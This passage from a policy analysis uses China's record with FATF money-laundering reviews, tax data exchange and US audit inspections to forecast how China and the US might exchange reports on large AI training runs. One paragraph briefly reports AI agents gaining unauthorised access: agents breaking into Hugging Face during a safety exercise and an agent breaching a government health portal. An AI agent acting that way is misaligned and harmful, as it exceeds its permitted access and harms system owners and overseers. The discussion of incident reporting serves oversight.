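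Businesses outside traditional finance did much worse. Online lenders made little or no effort to apply the checks. Estate agents, lawyers and similar businesses generally didn't apply them either, and reported virtually no suspicious transactions. Cloud companies would be just as new to such duties, so at first they might comply more like the online lenders than the banks. But regulators would have far fewer companies to watch, and a threshold in FLOP leaves a company less room for judgement than a duty to report whatever looks suspicious.

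FATF found that owners could hide fairly easily by registering a company through a nominee, or "straw person". Some financial institutions did not fully understand what a beneficial owner was, according to Conventus Law (2019).

Penalties were small. The central bank imposed about RMB 41 million a year in fines under the money-laundering rules, or RMB 0.16 for every RMB 1 million of Chinese bank assets, which FATF put at RMB 252 trillion.

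After assessing China's anti-money laundering efforts, FATF put the country in "enhanced follow-up", which requires more frequent progress reports, rather than in the review process that can lead to the grey list. Caixin Global's *China gets passing grade from international review of its anti-money laundering efforts* (2019) described this as a "relief to China". FDD (2019), a hawkish Washington think tank, saw a plausible case for putting China through the review process. China had come close to entering it. Under FATF's rules for that round, a country could enter with 20 or more ratings of partially compliant or non-compliant, and China had 18. A country could also enter with low or moderate marks on nine of the eleven outcomes, at least two of them low, and China had eight, including four low marks.

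### Repairs before the next visit

China then improved its technical ratings quickly. FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021) rated it compliant or largely compliant on 31 recommendations, up from 22. FATF's 2022 update of the same title raised two more ratings, including the one for company ownership, but left four recommendations at non-compliant, three of which concerned businesses outside finance.

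These updates cover only the rules. FATF's *Follow Up Report China 2022* (2022) states that it does not assess progress on effectiveness, so the low marks for effectiveness from 2019 are still the latest. They may well be out of date, because several of the main reforms came later. Companies have had to report their beneficial owners since November 2024, and the revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, which took effect on 1 January 2025, extended duties to more businesses outside finance and raised penalties.

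In September 2026 the central bank issued four penalties totalling more than RMB 50 million, according to the business news outlet Yicai. That is more than the yearly average in the 2019 report, though some of the new penalties may be for other offences.

New rules on sanctions lists followed on 16 February 2026. FATF had criticised China for having no asset-freezing rule that covered everyone, and the new rules apply to all organisations and individuals. A commentator in ECNS's *Latest AML rules to lift security* (2026) said the rules would help China prepare for its next evaluation.

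The timing suggests that China treats evaluations as deadlines. It finished its national assessment of money-laundering risks just before the evaluators' 2018 visit. After its first evaluation in 2007, it went straight into enhanced follow-up, moved to ordinary follow-up in October 2008 and left follow-up in 2012. China would probably comply more slowly with a compute standard that had no scheduled reviews.

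FATF has not announced the result of its current evaluation of China. The IMF is leading it again, according to the People's Bank of China's *Chinese Delegation Attends the Second Plenary of the FATF-XXXIV* (2025). FATF's calendar put the visit in June 2026 at the earliest and the plenary discussion in February 2027. On 22 November 2026, Yicai quoted a central bank official who said preparations had entered their final sprint that year. FATF published its latest report on Singapore on 6 May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore effective in tackling financial crime including money laundering* (2026), about three months after the plenary date in the calendar. The same interval would put China's report in about May 2027. China will also receive a roadmap of actions with deadlines, which FATF (2026) now requires for every country it evaluates.

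The United States goes through the same process and also has trouble identifying who owns companies. An evaluation team visited in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), and *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis, 2026) says the team's report found "longstanding gaps" in corporate transparency. In March 2025, four months after China began requiring companies to report their owners, the US Treasury exempted American companies from doing so. A compute standard would therefore have to test the owner field in both countries' customer records.

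### How China exchanges financial intelligence

Each FATF member has a financial intelligence unit, an office that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions and analyses them for investigators. China's unit has three largely independent parts: a monitoring centre, a bureau at the central bank, and offices in 36 central bank branches. In 2019, none of them had access to all the data, and a branch office needed its president's signature before it could pass information to other authorities. A register of training runs could have the same problem if each province kept its own. FATF raised the unit's technical rating in 2021.

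Mainland China was not a member of the Egmont Group, the main network for exchange between financial intelligence units, in 2020, and it does not appear to have joined since. FATF recommended that China make an "unconditional application", according to AML Intelligence (2020). The wording suggests that Beijing had attached a condition, probably about Taiwan, whose unit is a member. A dispute unrelated to money laundering may therefore have kept China out for years. A compute body would face the same question about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

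China can still exchange intelligence bilaterally. Its monitoring centre signed a memorandum with the US Treasury's unit in December 2015, for example. But in 2019 it sent far fewer requests abroad than it received. FATF urged China to ask for information more often and to answer other countries faster.

Legal assistance, the formal channel for obtaining evidence in criminal cases, was also slow. Chinese authorities first had to confirm that each request was consistent with Chinese law, and the decision passed through a complicated chain of offices. The authorities could speed up urgent cases, and cooperation with some neighbouring countries worked well, but other governments gave FATF mixed reviews of China's assistance. A 180-day training run could end before a foreign government got an answer through this channel.

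The revised Anti-Money Laundering Law adopted stricter international rules but also strengthened Beijing's control over what information leaves the country. If a foreign government bypasses agreed channels and asks a bank in China directly for customer records, the bank may not comply on its own authority and must tell its regulator. The bank may, however, give a foreign authority summary information on compliance or business operations after reporting the request.

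### Bank accounts and tax

China shares much more under the Common Reporting Standard, a scheme developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Banks in each participating country identify accounts held by tax residents of other countries. They report the holder's name, address, tax number and balance to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the holder's home country once a year.

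The demand came from the G20, which includes China and endorsed the standard in 2014. The threat of a tax-haven blacklist put pressure on most countries, but China was not an obvious target and had a say in the policy. China ratified the underlying tax convention in 2015, ordered its banks to begin the checks in July 2017 and made its first exchange in September 2018. It now exchanges data with around 100 countries and territories.

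China declined to help other countries collect their taxes or deliver their legal documents. Recipients may normally use the data only for tax purposes, so an annual file on bank accounts does not become a general source of evidence against Chinese companies.

China also does not appear to exchange this data automatically with the United States, which never joined the standard and relies on its own 2010 law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act. That law puts a 30% tax on certain payments to foreign banks that refuse to report American customers. In June 2014, the two countries agreed in substance on how to apply it, but they do not appear to have signed the agreement.

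The scheme is good evidence that China can send personal data abroad on a fixed schedule. The files identify the people who control certain companies, a field that would need special treaty terms in a training-run report. But each country mostly receives information about its own taxpayers. Germany, for example, receives data on German residents with accounts in Shanghai. Chinese tax offices have used foreign data to pursue residents with undeclared income abroad, so the exchange serves China's interests. A report on the Hangzhou developer would give the US government information about a Chinese company, which is a much bigger concession.

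### American inspectors and Chinese audits

A dispute over audits came closer to that situation. US law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China refused to give PCAOB inspectors full access, citing sovereignty and state secrecy.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. This put about 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, at risk of a ban. In April 2022 China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials should lead such inspections. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August, 20 months after the act passed.

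The PCAOB said it could choose any firm and any audit, see complete working papers and interview staff. The Chinese regulator said the Americans would get the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the Americans could have full access even with Chinese officials involved.

More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong in autumn 2022 examining eight audits by two firms. They could read some personal data only on site. In December 2022 the PCAOB declared that it had complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which suggests that the inspectors saw more than a selection of good files. It carried out further inspections in 2023 and 2024.

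China may have kept the most sensitive companies out of future inspections. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and thin trading, but the timing suggests that the inspections were also a reason. The PCAOB said the first inspections still included some state-owned companies. Beijing might similarly move sensitive training runs to exempt sites before a compute standard took effect.

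On 5 August 2022, China suspended cooperation with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. It still signed the audit agreement three weeks later. China seems to have been willing to cut off routine exchanges, but not to risk access to American investors.

### How far the comparison holds

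China had something to lose by staying out of any of these schemes. A bad result from FATF could have hurt its banks, and Alibaba would have lost its American listing. The threat of exclusion is weaker in computing because the United States already withholds its best chips from China. The audit agreement removed the danger of delisting that had led China to sign, but an American promise to sell China better chips would be easier to reverse after China had handed over the reports.

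Compute reports are also more dangerous to share than money-laundering reports. Money-laundering checks target criminals whom both governments usually want to catch, while a training-run report could incriminate a company that Beijing wants to protect. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. That suspension may be a better guide than China's banking record to how it would treat reports with military value.

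China's new sanctions rules show how much it cares who decides which names go on a sanctions list. The rules require companies to freeze assets based on a Chinese terrorism list, United Nations Security Council resolutions and names chosen by the central bank. China can veto Security Council resolutions, and the rules include no American list. Beijing would find it much easier to accept compute rules from a body in which it had a vote than to enforce American export controls under another name.

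The sample is also biased towards cooperation because it includes only schemes that China eventually joined. In the Nuctech and JD.com cases, by contrast, Beijing blocked the European Commission's requests for records.

### Predictions for a compute standard

China would probably adopt the rules if it had helped to write them and they applied equally to American companies. The time needed could vary a lot. The audit agreement came less than two years after the American law, tax exchange began four years after the G20 endorsed it, and the revised Anti-Money Laundering Law took effect nearly six years after the 2019 evaluation.

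China would probably enforce the standard well for the fields that appear on the provider's bills, such as the customer's name and the number of chips, and less well for the owner and the purpose. Resellers and developers with their own clusters would be the hardest to supervise, as businesses outside finance have been under FATF's standards. Enforcement might improve quickly if Beijing wanted the reports for its own planning, because FATF found Chinese investigators skilled and well equipped for the crimes the authorities cared about.

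China is unlikely to share individual reports with the United States without a threat or reward as strong as the one in the audit dispute. It is more likely to accept a fixed annual exchange between ministries than a right to ask questions during a run, and more likely to share summary figures than customers' names. Based on this record, the Chinese industry ministry would probably receive a mostly accurate report on the Hangzhou run, but the US Commerce Department would not.

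The evaluation due in 2027 will test part of this forecast. A higher effectiveness mark for company ownership would suggest that China's new filings help officials find real owners, which would make the owner field more credible. A higher mark for international cooperation would be weaker evidence about compute, because Beijing has much less to lose by helping to trace a fraudster's money than by revealing where a Chinese company trains its models.

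## Choose how much to exchange and count the political cost

China and the United States could run the same customer checks without telling each other anything, or they could open their cloud companies' files to each other on request. In 2026 they agreed only to warn each other about AI incidents, and they do not appear to have settled what counts as one. More detailed exchanges would make false reports easier to find, but they would require more new laws and cause both governments more political trouble at home.

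### Five levels of exchange

Suppose the Hangzhou run reaches 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP, so that the provider has to report it. What the US Commerce Department learned would depend on the level of exchange:

- Under **parallel national rules**, it would learn nothing, because the report would stay with the Chinese industry ministry.
- With **incident alerts**, it would hear about the model only if something went badly wrong, for example if the model broke into American servers.
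- With **national totals**, the run would be part of a quarterly figure for all reportable training in China.
- With **notices of individual runs**, it would receive some or all of the eight fields from the Chinese ministry.
- With **customer records on request**, it could also ask for the contract, the usage logs and the ownership papers.

| Level | Chinese legal change | US legal change | What it exposes | How a false statement could come to light |
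|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national rules | Duties to check owners and purposes and to report large runs, including on private clusters | A final rule on customer checks that covers domestic customers, and a new legal basis for training reports | Only the rules and how well they work | Outside reviewers could test each system, as FATF does |
| Incident alerts | A duty to report serious AI incidents to one agency, which may warn Washington | A matching federal duty | The incident, and perhaps a weakness in a model | The victim's own logs may contradict the alert |
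| National totals | A ruling that the totals are neither important data nor state secrets | A duty to report runs, so that officials have figures to add up | How much large-scale training each country does | Comparison with installed capacity and published models |
| Notices of individual runs | Authority for the ministry to share reports, and treaty terms for the owner's name | A statute or valid regulation that lets officials give business secrets to Beijing | Up to eight fields per run | Checks of the fields against each other, satellite images and later models |
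| Customer records on request | A standing procedure for approving requests, with a list of permitted questions | Similar authority for contracts and logs | One customer's owners, contracts and use of the chips | Comparison of logs with bills, electricity records and ownership filings |

Totals and notices depend on the domestic reporting duties in the first row. Incident alerts could start without those duties, because a government can pass on a warning about an attack without knowing how much computing went into the model.

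A false national total would be very hard to detect. China's AI computing capacity in mid-2026, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in a quarter. Five hidden runs the size of the Hangzhou one would use 8% of that. The country's capacity grew by roughly 17% in the second quarter of 2026, so foreign analysts could easily mistake the hidden runs for an error in their own estimates.

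Notices allow a better check. Twenty thousand Ascend 910Cs could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days at full speed. If a notice listed that many chips but a total of only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the chips would have run at 12% of their peak, and the recipient would have good reason to ask why. A careful liar would also understate the number of chips, or send no notice at all. The recipient would then need the provider's logs, which it could get only through the exchange of customer records.

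### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), includes both but calls the technology artificial intelligence.

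The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. China's Foreign Ministry had said only that it respected the American term, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The difference is harmless in a dialogue but could cause confusion in a legal text, because many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A threshold in FLOP would avoid the problem.

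Neither version of the AI agreement mentions cloud customers or training runs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the agreement, had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

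The first session of the dialogue has probably taken place. A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that it had, according to Yicai. Four days later the ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had set up the dialogue within their trade talks of 20 to 23 September, and that the next session was due by the end of November (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The White House also wrote of the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one. But The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* still described the talks expected in November as the first. The September session may have been only a short part of the trade negotiations.

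It is less clear whether the November session took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, so the two governments may count that meeting as the November session.

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This exchange would help both governments write similar rules but would not give either information about a particular model or customer.

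### An incident channel needs domestic reports

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that each government first needs a domestic rule requiring its big AI companies to disclose serious incidents. Without such a rule, Washington could promise to warn Beijing about an incident that no American company had to disclose. Once both governments have one, they could agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably have to assign technical staff to the work.

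Triolo's likely trigger for an alert is an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Agents have already done this elsewhere. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce far fewer alerts than Triolo's.

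Both countries have some of the domestic rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, though not to the federal government. China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. But that duty falls mainly on the operator of the affected network, so a developer whose agent broke into someone else's server might not have to report the break-in.

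A customer standard would help here even if the two governments exchanged no customers' names. Suppose an American hospital traces an attack to rented servers in Inner Mongolia, and Washington uses the channel to warn Beijing. The Chinese authorities would need to find out quickly who was renting the servers and who could stop the agents. If the cloud company had checked its customers and made its resellers do the same, it could answer within hours. Beijing could then tell Washington, without identifying the developer, that the attack had ended.

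However, the channel would be a poor starting point for exchanging training reports, because these concern a competitor's lawful work, while an incident alert concerns harm that has already begun and that the recipient usually wants to stop. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

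### The remote access rule and the Shenzhen meeting

The US Commerce Department announced the remote access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also called for consultation. The Foreign Ministry described the rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)).

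The meeting went ahead despite the dispute. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV. Trump said he and Xi both saw safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" as positive, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

Bessent gave a more definite account the next day. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese news agency's wording was much looser. It quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control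 AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

The military agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that either side would accept reporting, because a promise of human control that nobody can check is easier to make than a notice of a training run, which gives the other side something to check.

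By early December, China did not appear to have taken any countermeasure that it linked to the rule. It had announced export controls on some walking and wheeled-leg robots from 29 December, and restrictions on selected AI and biotechnology products were reportedly to follow. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, does not present these measures as retaliation.

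China has good reasons to wait before retaliating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg (in an article carried by NDTV) that reimposing controls on rare earths would end the trade truce. China instead extended its suspension of some of those controls until January, according to Sky News Arabia. The truce ends on 10 January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain American licences, so China could still retaliate.

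Relations have also worsened over new Chinese rules that affect customer checks. On 30 November three US government bodies warned companies that under these rules China could seize their assets for obeying American sanctions or export controls, and that checking supply chains also carried risks. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where AI regulation is reportedly on the agenda alongside trade and Taiwan.

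### The cost in Washington

An American president who agreed to exchange notices of individual runs with China would be accused of handing industrial secrets to a rival. The accusation would be partly true, because Beijing would learn about unannounced American models and would probably receive more notices than it sent.

The politics of chips make this worse, because an administration accused of helping China too much would have little reason to send China reports on OpenAI's training runs. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress takes office in January. Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned as Nvidia's chief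 executive in November after a scandal.

Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He could argue that an agreement between two governments is different, especially since he has endorsed minimal safeguards. Some Democrats want far stricter domestic rules. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for instance, has called for a pause in advanced AI development. Her position might help pass a reporting duty for American companies, but she might not want Beijing to see the reports.

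How much the two governments exchange affects who in Washington has to agree. The administration set up the dialogue and agreed to the incident channel without new legislation. Notices of individual runs would need clear legal authority to disclose business secrets, and a statute granting it would have to pass Congress, where objections are most likely. National totals would be easier, particularly if the government published them instead of sending them privately to Beijing. Members of Congress would then see what China saw, and no official could be accused of making a secret concession.

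### The cost in Beijing

Chinese leaders would face the opposite charge, that they had accepted foreign supervision while Washington was still withholding chips. Officials have made this objection easier to raise by insisting on equal treatment. On 28 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the incident channel was closer to the American approach of narrow safety measures than to China's broader plans for AI governance. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that relations with Washington should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Lianhe Zaobao. He also welcomed direct talks, so Beijing's preference for the UN does not rule out a bilateral arrangement.

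The White House fact sheet uses the same three words for the relationship as a whole. A compute standard could define them precisely by setting the same threshold, fields and deadline for both countries. The remote access rule does not meet that definition because it applies to Chinese companies but not American ones.

Chen Hong of East China Normal University makes this argument in more detail. He told Global Times that the rule turns domestic export controls into "extraterritorial control over global digital infrastructure". He also called it discriminatory because it exempts eligible American companies from some of the new licence requirements. He is right that the rule favours these companies, though Washington can supervise an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that Washington could redefine any normal commercial channel as a "security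 loophole". His argument would imply that each new compute report could show Washington what to restrict next.

Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, so these quotations are good evidence of Beijing's public case but only weak evidence of what it would accept in private. Other scholars are less combative. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said that summits would not change the American decision to compete with China. Fudan University (2026), writing after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, described the long-term prospects for AI cooperation as promising.

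Chinese companies already face foreign supervision, whatever their government decides. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the remote access rule, warns that companies involved in the rule's ownership checks cannot claim ignorance because they did not look, ask or keep records. Beijing could therefore present a common standard as an improvement, since it would replace some one-sided American questions with duties that apply to both countries. But that works only if Washington stops asking those questions, which it has not offered to do.

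The choice of negotiator may also cause suspicion. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and according to a Politico report cited by Global Times, he also pushed through the remote access rule. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether he would use information from the dialogue to support the rule.

### Chips in return for reports

One way to meet the Chinese objection would be to offer access to advanced chips in return for reports. Heim and colleagues proposed this for reluctant states in general. Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly proposed such a deal with the other, but American export rules contain small versions of it in the customer checks attached to some chip licences and the reports on rentals for recommender systems.

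The deal would have to go well beyond what Washington now allows. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, a reported training run is hardly better than an unreported one, because China gets the model either way.

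China might refuse because the chips are worth less to it than Washington assumes. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chip industry. Beijing would not want Huawei to lose customers to a supplier that Washington could cut off again. But ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, so Chinese developers do have a use for the chips despite the low orders inside China. Washington would therefore probably do better to offer permission to rent chips abroad.

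Rentals would also make the bargain easier to enforce than sales, which are permanent. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so about 16,000 H200s would match the Hangzhou developer's 20,000 Ascend 910Cs. Their aggregate TPP would be about 253 million, 21 times the limit in the remote access rule. If Washington let the developer rent them in Malaysia for 180 days in return for a full report, Washington could end the rental as soon as the reports stopped. China could stop reporting if Washington withdrew the permission, so each side would risk one rental period at a time.

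The deal would still need three conditions to be credible:

1. **The reports have to cover training inside China too.** Otherwise the developer could report its run in Malaysia and train a larger model in Inner Mongolia without telling anyone abroad.
2. **Washington has to promise not to use the reports to punish past chip purchases.** Without that promise, a developer with smuggled chips at home would never join. Critics in Congress would call it an amnesty for smugglers, and they would be partly right.
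3. **The permission has to be a fixed exception in the regulations, with a notice period before BIS can withdraw it.** The present offer to consider licences case by case gives a developer nothing to plan a six-month run around.

Even a fixed exception would be only moderately secure, because BIS can change its rules overnight, as it did in November. In the trade truce, a comparable arrangement, both governments have suspended measures against each other for limited periods and renewed some of the suspensions. But Washington says that Beijing has not kept its promise to ease the supply of rare earths. To avoid a similar dispute, a chips-for-reports deal would need to define in advance what counts as a missing or false report.

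The remote access rule could create the pressure that the threat of delisting created in the audit dispute, if Chinese companies could regain access by reporting. For now, they can regain it only through a licence or the narrow exception for recommender systems. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500, so cloud companies could propose a wider exception for reported rentals before it decides on a final version.
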